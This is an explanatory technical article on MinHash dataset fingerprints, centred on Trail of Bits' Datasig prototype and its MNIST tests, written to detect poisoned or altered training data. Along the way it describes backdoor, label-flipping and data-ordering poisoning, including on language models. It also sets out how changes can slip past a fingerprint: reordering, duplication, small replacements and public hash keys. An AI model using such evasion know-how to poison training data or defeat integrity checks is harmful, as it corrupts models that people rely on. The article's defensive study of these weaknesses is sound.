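# MinHash dataset fingerprints for detecting poisoned or modified training data

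## What a dataset fingerprint is and how MinHash compares two sets

A dataset fingerprint is a short list of numbers computed from a dataset. Comparing two fingerprints, each a few kilobytes, lets someone estimate how much content the datasets share without needing the datasets themselves. MinHash is the method that produces the fingerprints. The security company Trail of Bits uses it in *Datasig* (2025), a prototype for recording which data a model was trained on and detecting compromised datasets.

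Such tools are a response to data poisoning. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from its training data, so an attacker can add or alter training items to make the model misbehave in a way the attacker chose. An item is one data point, such as an image with its label or a text document. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts these attacks by their aim. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, while targeted poisoning changes its predictions on a few chosen ones. Backdoor poisoning plants a trigger, for instance a small patch added to some training images along with a false label. The trained model then gives the false label to any image that carries the patch.

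The changes can be small. In label flipping, the attacker alters only the labels of the images or recordings. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 audio clips of city traffic, and made it fail on one class by relabelling trucks as cars, which corrupted fewer than 0.5% of the labels. In clean-label attacks, the attacker modifies the examples but leaves every label correct. Filtering can catch some poisoned data, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding it in a large training corpus may be very difficult.

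Fingerprinting compares a dataset with a reference dataset instead of searching for items that look malicious. The warning sign is a difference if the reference is a trusted release, or similarity if the reference is already known to be bad. The method is only as good as the reference. If a trusted release is itself poisoned, an equally poisoned copy will match it perfectly and raise no warning.

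### Has anything changed, how much, and which items?

A user who has downloaded a dataset may want to know whether it has changed since its release, how much, or which items are different. Hash functions can be used to answer all three questions. A hash function turns data of any length into a value of fixed length, and the same input always gives the same value. With a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, changing the input even slightly gives an unrelated value, and nobody can feasibly construct two inputs with the same value.

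An exact digest, which is one cryptographic hash of the whole dataset, shows whether anything has changed. Checking hashes is standard advice, and the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies recommend checksums and cryptographic hashes in *AI Data Security* (2025) to verify that nobody has altered data in storage or transmission. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same check for data collected from the web, where the provider publishes hashes and the downloader compares the data against them in case someone has taken over a domain and replaced its content. But an exact digest doesn't show how much changed, because correcting one typing error alters it as thoroughly as replacing half the data. Shuffling the items also changes the digest, unless the user first converts the dataset to a canonical form, a standard set of bytes or hashes that leaves out order and other irrelevant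 details.

To find out which items changed, a user needs a hash list, a published list with one cryptographic hash for each item. If a hash appears in only one of two lists, its item is new, missing or altered. A hash list also works well with a single hash for the whole dataset. Dahme hashes each clip together with its label, then combines those hashes into one root value. Flipping one label changes the root, and the individual hashes show which clip was affected.

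A hash list covers all three questions, since a user can also count the differences, and it is the better tool where one is available. However, at 32 bytes per hash, a list for a billion documents takes up 32 gigabytes, and anyone who has a copy of a document can check whether it is in the dataset. A MinHash fingerprint stays the same length however large the dataset grows, and it exposes hash values for only a few items, but it only estimates how much has changed and does not show where.

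| | Exact digest | Fingerprint | Hash list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Has anything changed? | Roughly how much has changed? | Which items have changed? |
| Length | 32 bytes (SHA-256) | 3.2 kilobytes for 400 values of 8 bytes | 32 bytes per item |
| Effect of altering one item in a billion | A different digest | Almost certainly none | One hash disappears and another appears |

The last row shows why a fingerprint should not replace a digest. The Datasig library from Trail of Bits outputs both for the same dataset.

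"Fingerprint" has other meanings in research on training data. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) uses "dataset fingerprint" for the statistical traces that a dataset leaves in a model trained on it, such as an unusually low prediction error on texts the model has seen. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-Filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2025) uses the word for the patterns of formatting, vocabulary and content that a filtering pipeline leaves in a text dataset. A classifier can still recognise these patterns in the output of models trained on the dataset. Both of these kinds of fingerprint can be detected from a trained model. A MinHash fingerprint is computed from the data itself, so linking it to a model requires a record that the model was trained on that data.

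### From duplicate web pages to overlapping sets

MinHash came out of web search. Researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation built the search engine AltaVista in 1995. In *Identifying and Filtering Near-Duplicate Documents* (2000), Andrei Broder recalls his colleague Chuck Thacker complaining that half the first page of results was often variants of one document. Thacker wanted a scheme that would give near-duplicates the same fingerprint. Broder at first refused, because fingerprints as he knew them were meant to differ whenever two documents differed at all. His eventual solution, published in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997), was to treat each document as a set and estimate how much two sets overlap. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues tried it on 30 million documents from an April 1996 AltaVista crawl. At a similarity threshold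 of 50%, they found 3.6 million clusters containing 12.3 million documents. In 2.1 million of those clusters all the documents were identical, so an ordinary hash of each page would have found them. The other 1.5 million clusters, with 7 million documents, included pages that were merely similar, and finding those required the new method. By 2000 AltaVista had been filtering near-duplicates this way for three years.

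Broder's measure of overlap, which he called resemblance, is the Jaccard similarity. For two sets A and B it is the number of items they share, divided by the number of distinct items in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A ∩ B is the set of items in both A and B, A ∪ B is the set of items in either, and the bars mean "the number of items in". J is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

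The effect of a modification on J depends on its type. For a dataset of n distinct items, deleting m of them gives a J of (n − m)/n between the old and new versions, and adding m new ones gives n/(n + m). Replacing m items with new ones gives (n − m)/(n + m), because each replacement removes one shared item and adds one to the total. Replacing one item in a hundred therefore lowers J to 99/101, or about 0.98. A flipped label counts as a replacement if the label is hashed with the item. In Dahme's dataset, flipping 0.5% of the labels would replace 48 items and lower J to 0.99. If the fingerprint covered only the audio, J would stay at 1.

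J ignores repeated items, which matters for poisoning. A dataset that contains one item a thousand times has the same J with any other dataset as an otherwise identical dataset that contains the item once. Broder suggests numbering the repeats and treating each numbered copy as a separate element.

Jaccard similarity is also a poor guide to whether one dataset lies inside another. If a known-bad collection of 1,000 items is part of a training set of a million, J is only 0.001, although the whole collection is present. Broder defined a second measure for this, containment, which divides the number of shared items by the size of A alone. With the bad collection as A, containment would equal 1. Estimating it needs a record that grows with the dataset, while a fixed-length record is enough for J. If the sizes of both sets are known, the number of shared items can still be calculated from J, as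 J(|A| + |B|)/(1 + J). But the estimate is hardly usable when J is this small, because two 400-value fingerprints would have no matching values about two times in three.

### The MinHash algorithm

Computing J directly requires both datasets, or both hash lists. MinHash estimates it from k numbers per dataset:

1. Both parties agree on k hash functions, each of which assigns every possible item a number as if at random.
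2. Each party applies the first function to every item in its dataset and keeps only the smallest result.
3. Each party does the same with the remaining functions. The k smallest values, in order, are the fingerprint.
4. Whoever compares the fingerprints counts the positions at which they agree and divides by k. The result is the estimate of J.

The program computes the fingerprint in one pass over the data, storing the smallest value so far for each hash function. The order of the items does not affect the result.

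The method works because, under one random hash function, the smallest values of A and B agree with probability exactly J. The proof is short. Assume that no two different items receive the same value, and let x be the item with the smallest value in the whole of A ∪ B. There are two cases:

- If x belongs to both sets, it is the minimum of each, so the two minima are equal.
- If x belongs to only one set, say A, then the minimum of A is the value of x. Every item in B has a larger value, so the minimum of B is larger too, and the two differ.

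The minima therefore agree exactly when x is in A ∩ B. Since the function is random, each item in A ∪ B is equally likely to be x, so the minima agree with probability |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is J.

Each of the k positions is a separate trial that succeeds with probability J. *Differentially Private Sketches for Jaccard Similarity Estimation* (Aumüller, Bourgeat and Schmurr, 2020) calls the share of matching positions an unbiased estimate of J, meaning that it averages out to J over many random choices of hash functions. The typical error of a single estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as k grows.

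The proof assumes that the hash functions are random enough to give every item the same chance of being the minimum. A truly random ordering of all possible 64-bit values would be far too large to store, so implementations use simpler families of functions. Broder reports that random linear functions are likely to suffice in practice. The proof also assumes that the functions are independent of the data. The two minimums match with probability J when the functions are drawn at random for two fixed datasets, but the proof gives no guarantee for data that someone chose after seeing the functions.

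### A worked example

Let dataset A contain items 1 to 6. Someone replaces item 6 with a new item, 7, to produce dataset B. The sets share five items out of seven distinct ones, so J = 5/7, or about 0.71. The four hash functions are linear, and "mod 11" means the remainder after division by 11:

- h₁(x) = (3x + 1) mod 11
- h₂(x) = (5x + 2) mod 11
- h₃(x) = (6x + 7) mod 11
- h₄(x) = (7x + 10) mod 11

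| Item | In A | In B | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 4 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 10 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | yes | yes | 2 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | yes | yes | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | yes | no | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 7 | no | yes | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **Smallest in A** | | | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Smallest in B** | | | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The fingerprint of A is (2, 0, 2, 1) and that of B is (0, 0, 2, 1). They agree at three of the four positions, so the estimate is 0.75. With k = 4, the only possible estimates are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and 0.75 is the closest of these to 0.71.

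The table also shows how a change can go unnoticed. The fingerprint changed after the replacement only because the new item has the value 0 under h₁. If someone had just deleted item 6, which supplies none of the minima of A, the fingerprint would have stayed at (2, 0, 2, 1) and the estimate would have been 1, against a true J of 5/6. Items 2 and 3 supply no minima either, so deleting all three would halve the dataset without changing the fingerprint. An exact digest or a hash list would reveal the deletion. In general, with k hash functions, two sets with similarity J have identical fingerprints with probability J to the power k. For J = 5/7, that is 26% with four functions and practically zero with 400.

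Running every item through k functions is slow when k is large. Broder's 1997 paper used a faster variant that applies a single function and keeps the several smallest values instead of one. Under h₄, for example, the four smallest values are 1, 2, 5 and 6 for A, and 1, 2, 4 and 5 for B. The comparison merges the two lists and takes the four smallest distinct values, 1, 2, 4 and 5. Three of these occur in both lists, so the estimate is again 0.75.

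### Locality-sensitive hashing, and two uses of MinHash

MinHash is a form of locality-sensitive hashing (LSH). Musco (2024), in *COMPSCI 514*, a university course on algorithms, describes LSH as designing a hash function so that the more similar two inputs are, the more likely they are to collide, meaning they receive the same value. A cryptographic hash, by contrast, should give unrelated values even to near-identical inputs. For a single MinHash value, the probability of a collision equals the similarity of the two sets. Other LSH methods suit other measures of similarity or other resource limits. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) compares MinHash with SimHash, which saves space by storing only one signature per text but makes it harder to tell apart texts whose signatures are close. LSH is mainly used for search. A program sorts items into buckets by hash value and compares only those in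 the same bucket, often after grouping several values into bands to control how similar two items must be.

MinHash has two uses for training data that are easy to confuse because both apply the same algorithm and differ only in the elements of the sets. Broder noted in 1997 that the procedure works for arbitrary sets.

The older use gives each document its own fingerprint. The set's elements are shingles, or runs of w consecutive words. Broder's example is the text "a rose is a rose is a rose", which has three different four-word shingles: "a rose is a", "rose is a rose" and "is a rose is". Its similarity to "a rose is a flower which is a rose" is 60% with one-word shingles, 50% with two-word and about 43% with three-word. Longer shingles are more sensitive to word order, but they also make small edits reduce the similarity more, since changing one word affects up to w shingles. A long document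 with one altered word still stays very similar to the original. Developers of language models use this method to remove near-duplicates from their training text, and *A Survey of LLM × DATA* cites a case in which they applied it to both single code samples and whole repositories.

The other use, which Trail of Bits adopts in Datasig, gives the whole dataset one fingerprint. Datasig first hashes each data point with an ordinary hash function, then runs MinHash on the set of hashes. Each element of the set now represents an entire data point, so two elements match only if their data points are identical. Adding a comma to a document therefore has the same effect as replacing it with unrelated text. The fingerprint measures how many data points someone changed, but not how heavily they edited each one.

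Also keeping a fingerprint for every document would fill that gap, but it would take more storage than the hash list that fingerprints are meant to avoid. Broder put the size of his fingerprints at 300 to 800 bytes per document, or 300 to 800 gigabytes for a billion documents.

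## Datasig, a prototype tested on MNIST

Trail of Bits announced Datasig on 2 May 2025, with the source code on GitHub. The company built it for tools that compile an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable record of the data, models and software that went into an AI system. An ordinary software bill of materials lists the libraries a model uses but not its training data. Trail of Bits says this data is difficult to record because datasets keep changing, so someone has to capture their exact state at training time, and because storing complete copies is often impractical, or legally risky if they contain personal information.

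According to Trail of Bits, fingerprints let AIBOM tools verify where a dataset came from and track it across model versions. The tools could also find models that share training data and may therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks, or flag models that might have learned from compromised data. The company also calls the fingerprints "unique" and accurate "across diverse dataset types", which is more than its published tests show.

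### From dataset to fingerprint

The published example uses MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. For the training images, Datasig works as follows:

1. It serialises each item, which means writing it out as a sequence of bytes.
2. It hashes each sequence, turning 60,000 items into 60,000 hash values.
3. It flattens the values into a set, which is the dataset's canonical form. Anything that does not affect this set cannot affect the fingerprint.
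4. It runs MinHash on the set with 400 hash functions, which produces a fingerprint of 400 values.

Computing the minima takes the most computation. With a separate hash function for each position, the work grows with the number of items times k, according to *HyperMinHash* (2017). For k = 400, that is 24 million hash computations for the MNIST training images and 400 billion for a billion documents. Trail of Bits gives an error margin "as small as 5%" for 400 values but doesn't state how likely the error is to stay within that margin.

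Trail of Bits calls Datasig's exact digest the dataset's UID. The example in *Dataset fingerprinting*, its documentation for the February 2026 version, computes the UID and the fingerprint separately. The fingerprint is not unique enough to replace the UID. If someone replaces one of the 60,000 training images, there is a 98.7% chance that all 400 values in the fingerprint stay the same.

### What the canonical form discards

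Shuffling a dataset or duplicating items in it does not change the fingerprint, however large k is, because the canonical form is a set. Keeping an ordered list with repeats would not reveal these changes either, because the smallest value in a list does not depend on order or repetition.

Ignoring order is usually sensible. Training software normally shuffles the items, so two copies of a dataset saved in different orders should produce equivalent models, and a fingerprint that distinguished them would raise false alarms. But an attacker who controls the order of items during training can damage the model without altering any of them.

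Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, introduced attacks of this kind. A training program adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors on one batch of items at a time, and relies on each batch being a random sample. Shumailov and colleagues trained a second, simpler model alongside the target, ranked the items by how badly this second model did on them, and used the ranking to decide the order in which the target received them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the target's best accuracy on test images fell from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%. It reached that level only in the first pass through the data, before the reordering began, and afterwards did little better than guessing. When they kept the batches intact and changed only their sequence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only to between 78% and 80%, and a classifier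 of news articles was almost as accurate as before.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor using only genuine, correctly labelled images. Each training adjustment combines the contributions of all the images in a batch, so the attacker can look for ordinary images that together push the model in nearly the same direction as poisoned ones would. In experiments with access to the target model, the resulting trigger worked 91% of the time on average, compared with 99% for a backdoor planted with altered images. Without access, it worked 68% of the time.

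Reordering has a much weaker effect in the one test on MNIST. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose 100 of the 60,000 training images and put them first, in an order meant to make some of the network's units stop responding. After five passes through the data, accuracy was 95.04%, against 95.93% with the normal order. The difference may be partly chance, because they ran each condition only once and moving 20 images lowered final accuracy more than moving 50 did. The reordered dataset's fingerprint would match the original's at all 400 positions.

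A cryptographic hash of the stored files would reveal that someone had rearranged them, but it would not reveal later reordering. Shumailov and colleagues describe such attacks from inside the operating system, the disk or the software that draws the random samples. Detecting them requires a record of the order in which the model received the items. Before Datasig, Trail of Bits engineers Brown, Travers and Khlaaf advised a US Army programme office, in *Trail of Bits's Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI*, that controlling the order of training data could be used to poison a model and that a static record cannot capture this. They recommended that AIBOMs include a way to follow data through each transformation to detect ordering attacks.

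Order can also determine whether poisoned data works. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that, in fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through the training data. They were similarly effective at the end if there were at least about 100 of them, but mostly failed at the beginning. Two training runs on data with the same fingerprint could therefore produce one model with a working backdoor and one without.

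The fingerprint does not reflect how many times an item is repeated, although repetition can affect what a model learns. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) cites earlier research in which removing duplicates from a language model's training text reduced its memorisation of passages. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 copies of one poisoned image to the MNIST training images. The copies would make up 1.6% of the enlarged dataset, but the canonical form would gain only one element, and the fingerprint would have a 99.3% chance of staying the same. If the image is already in the dataset, adding copies cannot change the fingerprint.

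If the repeats were numbered, as Broder suggested, the 1,000 copies would lower the Jaccard similarity to 60,000/61,000, or about 98.4%. Trail of Bits does not mention numbering in its description of Datasig.

The UID may also ignore order and repeats, but this is less clear. In Trail of Bits' *Dataset fingerprinting* for the first package version, from August 2025, the example reads the UID and the fingerprint from the same canonical object, which suggests that the UID ignores them too. The 2026 example computes the UID from the dataset itself, but Trail of Bits does not document whether the program flattens the items first. A user can test this by shuffling a dataset or repeating an item, then checking whether the UID changes.

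### Whether the fingerprint covers labels

Datasig can reveal label flipping only if the serialised bytes include the label. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists label flipping among the attacks that degrade a model's overall performance.

Datasig probably fingerprints MNIST's labels, though Trail of Bits does not state this. Datasig loads MNIST through PyTorch, a machine-learning library. According to PyTorch's *MNIST* documentation, reading an item returns the image and its class as a pair. Trail of Bits' example passes this whole pair to the serialiser, so Datasig receives the label. The documentation also describes a reverse function that turns the serialised bytes back into the item's usual representation. The bytes would have to include the label for this function to restore the complete pair.

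If the bytes leave out the labels, flipping a label would change neither the fingerprint nor a UID computed from the same bytes. Anyone who plans to rely on Datasig to detect label flipping should first change one label and check that the UID changes.

Serialisation can also make identical data look different. PyTorch lets users attach a transform to a dataset, such as a random crop applied each time a program reads an image. If Datasig reads images through a random transform, it may receive different bytes each time, and two fingerprints of the same files could have almost nothing in common. Users therefore need to fingerprint the data before any random transform, and both parties to a comparison must serialise their items the same way.

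### The four MNIST comparisons

Trail of Bits tested the method on four pairs of datasets built from MNIST. The last column of the table gives each estimate as a number of matching positions.

| Datasets compared | True similarity | Estimate | Error (percentage points) | Matches out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set with itself | 100% | 100% | 0 | 400 |
| Full training set and half of it | 50% | 52.5% | 2.5 | 210 |
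| Full training set and full test set | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Training and test sets merged, and full test set | 14.28% | 13% | 1.28 | 52 |

The two perfect results are useful checks that the program works, but they don't measure its accuracy, because a fingerprint far too short to be useful would produce the same results. Identical sets have identical minima under every hash function, so the estimate is 100% whether the fingerprint has 400 values or one. Sets with nothing in common can share a minimum only if two different items happen to receive the same hash value, so without such a collision their estimate is 0%.

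The other two comparisons test the estimator. If the estimates were exact, the half training set would have matched at 200 of the 400 positions and the merged set at about 57. The actual counts were 210 and 52, well within the variation expected by chance, so both results agree with the theory. However, each is a single estimate, and rerunning the test would give the same result because a given version of the program always returns the same fingerprint for the same data. Measuring the spread of the errors would take many repetitions with different hash functions, or many different datasets.

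The merged set also shows why Jaccard similarity is a poor guide to containment. It includes all 10,000 test images, but its estimated similarity to the test set is only 13%. Using the sizes of the two sets to convert that estimate into a number of shared images gives about 9,200, which is reasonably close to the true 10,000. For the half training set, the same calculation gives about 31,000 shared images, which is impossible because that set has only 30,000.

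None of the four tests involves poisoned data or an attacker. They also leave out similarities between 50% and 100%, where a lightly poisoned copy of a trusted dataset would lie. In a realistic case using the same images, Li and colleagues added 200 synthetic images, all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 training images and shuffled the result. For most choices of digit, the trained network's accuracy was about 86% to 88% after five passes, compared with about 96% for clean data. The similarity between the clean and poisoned datasets would be 60,000/60,200, or 99.7%. On average only 1.3 of the 400 values would change, and there is a 26% chance that none would, although the UID would reveal the change.

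Trail of Bits has published no results to support its claim of accuracy on diverse types of data, since all four comparisons use MNIST. But once Datasig has hashed the items, MinHash works the same way for text as for images, and its accuracy depends on the similarity, k and the quality of the hash functions. The canonical form differs between types of data. It determines which bytes represent an item and whether an insignificant change, such as a different file encoding, alters them. The MNIST comparisons do not test the effect of these differences, because both datasets in each pair come from the same files through the same loader.

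### Releases and unfinished work

Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry for the code, *Dataset fingerprinting for AIBOM*, dates the repository to November 2024 and lists its licence as AGPL-3.0, which lets anyone inspect and modify the program. Trail of Bits published the first installable package on 11 August 2025, three more versions later that month, and another three in February 2026. The last, version 0.0.7, came out on 18 February and was still the newest in late August.

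In the documentation for Datasig 0.0.7, Trail of Bits still calls the software a "proof-of-concept" and warns of frequent changes to how it works. The tool for measuring processing time supports only MNIST. The benchmark module, meant to compare the speed and accuracy of different fingerprinting methods on several datasets, is labeled "currently broken", a warning it did not have in August 2025. Anyone who wants the missing accuracy tests would have to repair the module or write their own.

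The 2026 version also renames the fingerprinting algorithm KeyedShaMinHash. A keyed hash function takes a second input, the key, and each key gives a different function. This is a convenient way to get the 400 functions that MinHash needs from a single one such as SHA. The keys need not be secret. The published example supplies no keys, so the program must use the same ones for everyone who runs it if their fingerprints are to be comparable, and anyone with the code can read them. Only keys hidden from an attacker could stop that attacker from predicting which items supply the minima.

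Fingerprints are comparable only if they were made with the same functions and the same canonical form, so a change to either would make stored fingerprints useless for comparison with new ones. Trail of Bits does not document whether version 0.0.7 produces the same values as earlier versions. The software has a setting for the configuration version, but "v0" is the only choice so far. It is safer to store the package version with each fingerprint and, if possible, to keep the dataset so that the fingerprint can be recomputed later.

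The roadmap that Trail of Bits published with the release includes further changes of this sort. The company was considering MinHash variants that use a single hash function, which would cut the 24 million computations for MNIST to about 60,000. It also planned to test alternatives to SHA-1, an older cryptographic hash function. In 2017, researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The rest of the roadmap covers support for datasets from the Hugging Face platform and from databases, streaming of data that is too large to load at once, and a faster implementation in a lower-level language than Python. The August 2025 documentation included instructions for streaming, but the documentation for version 0.0.7 does not.

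Trail of Bits also promised a technical whitepaper on the mathematics behind Datasig but does not appear to have published one. As of November 2026, the original announcement is the only post about the tool in its *machine learning* blog archive. There also appears to be no outside evaluation of Datasig, so the four MNIST comparisons appear to be the only published measurements of how well it works.

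## How small a change a 400-hash fingerprint can detect

A 400-value fingerprint has a 95% chance of revealing a change that lowers the Jaccard similarity J from 100% to 99.25%. In a dataset the size of MNIST's training set, that means adding about 450 items or replacing about 225. The 5% error margin that Trail of Bits gives for these fingerprints applies to estimating how similar two datasets are, and is not the smallest change a fingerprint can detect.

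### The error margin of an estimate

Each of the k positions matches with probability J, so comparing two fingerprints is like tossing a biased coin k times. The number of matches, like the number of heads, follows a binomial distribution. *ProbGraph* (2022), which uses MinHash to estimate overlaps in graphs, derives this by assuming that the hash functions are independent and perfectly random, which it calls "a usual assumption".

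The spread of the estimates follows from the coin tosses. One position counts as 1 with probability J and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is J(1 − J). The variances of independent positions add up, which gives kJ(1 − J) for the number of matches. Dividing the number of matches by k to get the estimate divides the variance by k². The result is the formula that Ertl (2017), in *SuperMinHash*, gives for the variance of the estimate, J(1 − J)/k. Its square root is the standard deviation:

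standard deviation = √(J(1 − J)/k)

For J = 0.5 and k = 400, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. When k is large, the binomial distribution is close to a normal distribution, an approximation that *A Minimal Variance Estimator for the Cardinality of Big Data Set Intersection* (2016) also uses. A normally distributed estimate is within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value 95% of the time, so the 95% error margin is 4.9 percentage points.

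*PrivMin* (2017) computes the exact probability that the estimate falls within a given margin by adding up the binomial probabilities of every number of matches inside that margin. For J = 0.5 and a margin of 5 points, this means 180 to 220 matches out of 400, and the probability is about 96%.

Trail of Bits' 5% figure is probably two standard deviations at J = 0.5, where the standard deviation is largest. Two standard deviations there equal 1/√k, which is exactly 5% for k = 400. This margin is not a strict limit, although Trail of Bits describes it as "bounded". At J = 0.5, about one estimate in 25 is off by more than 5 percentage points.

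The margin is smaller for datasets that are very similar or very different:

| True similarity | Expected mismatches out of 400 | Standard deviation (points) | 95% error margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 80% | 80 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 40 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 95% | 20 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The last row is only approximate because the distribution is lopsided when just four mismatches are expected. The exact binomial sum gives a 98% chance of an error of at most 1 point.

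The user doesn't know J and has to put the estimate into the formula instead. This works well for estimates in the middle of the range but fails at the top. If all 400 values match, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the datasets may still differ.

### Hoeffding's bound and the choice of k

Hoeffding's inequality provides a margin that holds for every J and every k, without the normal approximation. Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, states it for sums of independent variables that each stay within a fixed range. Here each position contributes 0 or 1, and the inequality becomes:

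probability of an error of at least ε ≤ 2 exp(−2kε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln 40/(2k)). For k = 400, Hoeffding's bound therefore guarantees an error below about 6.8 percentage points with 95% probability.

This margin is wider than the 4.9 points above because the inequality holds for any variable between 0 and 1 and doesn't use the binomial formula. It puts the probability of an error of 5 points or more at no more than 27%, while the actual probability is never more than about 6%. Someone checking a copy against a trusted release may only worry about estimates that are too high. *Set Similarity Search Beyond MinHash* (2016) states the inequality for one direction at a time, without the factor of 2, which lowers the guaranteed margin to 6.1 points.

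Both methods can be turned around to find the k needed for a given margin. With the normal approximation, k = (1.96/ε)² × J(1 − J), and using J = 0.5 covers the worst case:

| 95% error margin | k, normal approximation | k, Hoeffding's bound | Fingerprint size, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 385 | 738 | 3.1 kilobytes |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 4,612 | 19 kilobytes |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 18,445 | 77 kilobytes |
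| 0.5 points | 38,416 | 73,778 | 307 kilobytes |

Halving the margin takes four times as many hash functions. A 1-point margin takes about 9,600, which is 24 times the 400 that Datasig used in its experiments. The fingerprint would still be small, but computing it for the MNIST training images would take about 576 million hash computations instead of 24 million.

A more efficient algorithm might still need about as many values. For the same k, Ertl's SuperMinHash gives more precise estimates than MinHash, with roughly half the variance when the two sets together have fewer than k distinct items. The advantage shrinks as the sets grow, and with 60,000 distinct items and k = 400, Ertl's formula gives a variance only 0.7% lower than that of MinHash. SuperMinHash is also much faster on large datasets, so it would make a longer fingerprint faster to compute.

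### The MNIST results against the formula

Two of Trail of Bits' four MNIST comparisons involve partially overlapping datasets and can be checked against these figures. In the comparison between the full training set and half of it, the error was 2.5 points, exactly one standard deviation. About a third of such comparisons should have an error at least this large.

The merged set and the test set have a similarity of one in seven, so a 400-hash estimate of it has a standard deviation of 1.75 points and a 95% margin of 3.4 points. The actual error was 1.28 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce an error at least that large nearly half the time.

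However, these two results would not reveal a small fault. A program that consistently overestimated similarity by 2 points could easily have produced the same estimates. Trail of Bits' criterion, an expected error below 5%, is also easy to meet. A correct program would meet it about 96% of the time in the first comparison and more than 99% of the time in the second.

### Detecting a change

Someone checking for tampering only needs to know whether J is below 1, which is easier than estimating J precisely. Identical datasets always have identical fingerprints if both parties use the same hash functions and serialise the items in the same way. Under those conditions, a single mismatch proves that the data differ, with no risk of a false alarm.

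The remaining risk is that the fingerprint misses a change because all k positions match:

probability of missing a change = J^k

The detection threshold is the smallest change that alters the fingerprint with a stated probability. For a 95% chance of detection, J^k, the probability that the fingerprint stays the same, must be at most 0.05. With k = 400, this gives J = 0.05^(1/400), or 0.9925, so the threshold, 1 − J, is about 0.75%. The threshold is 0.17% for 50% detection and 1.14% for 99%.

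The 95% threshold is approximately 3/k. At that threshold, the fingerprint has three mismatches on average, and a count that averages three is zero about 5% of the time.

A tool that applies the margin of error for estimating similarity to detecting changes will miss changes unnecessarily. Suppose it allows for the 5-point margin by raising an alarm only when the estimated similarity falls below 95%, and someone replaces 914 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. J is then 97%, and the two fingerprints differ at about 12 positions. An alarm requires more than 20 mismatches, and the chance of that is only about 1%. If the tool raised an alarm at the first mismatch, it would miss the change about five times in a million.

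A longer fingerprint improves change detection more than it improves the similarity estimate. Quadrupling the number of hashes, k, halves the estimate's error margin but cuts the detection threshold to a quarter. With the 9,604 hashes needed for a margin of 1 percentage point, the threshold is about 0.03%.

This sensitivity depends on comparing the dataset with a near-identical reference. In *On the Privacy of Sublinear-Communication Jaccard Index Estimation via Min-hash*, Liang, Choi and colleagues studied the reverse problem of how well MinHash hides whether a particular item is in a set. They found that when the overlap is a constant fraction of both sets and the hash functions stay secret, the random error of the estimate is enough to hide one item from anyone who sees only the number of matches. The protection fails if the overlap is very large or very small. For example, two sets that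 share nothing never produce a match, so a single match reveals a shared item.

When a user checks a copy against the fingerprint of its own release, every position should match, so any mismatch stands out. If the reference shares only half its items with the copy, the number of matches varies by about 10 in either direction, and a few extra mismatches are hard to distinguish from that variation. A user should therefore compare a downloaded dataset with the fingerprint of exactly the same version.

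### Additions, deletions and replacements in 60,000 items

The number of items an attacker can change without being noticed depends on the type of change. For a dataset of n = 60,000 distinct items and a fingerprint with k = 400, the detection thresholds are:

| Change to m items | J | m for 95% detection | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | n/(n + m) | about 450 | 0.75% |
| Deletion | (n − m)/n | about 450 | 0.75% |
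| Replacement | (n − m)/(n + m) | about 225 | 0.375% |

Replacing an item is about twice as easy to detect as adding or removing one, because it gives the fingerprint two chances to change. The old item may have supplied one of the minima, and the new item may have a hash value below one of them.

Smaller changes can still be caught, but less reliably:

| Items changed out of 60,000 | Chance of detecting additions or deletions | Chance of detecting replacements |
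|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 6% | 12% |
| 60 | 33% | 55% |
| 100 | 49% | 74% |
| 225 | 78% | 95% |
| 450 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 600 | 98% | 99.97% |

A 400-hash fingerprint has about a 55% chance of detecting the replacement of 60 images, or one in a thousand. In this case, J is 59,940/60,060, or about 99.8%, so the chance of a miss is J^400, or about 45%.

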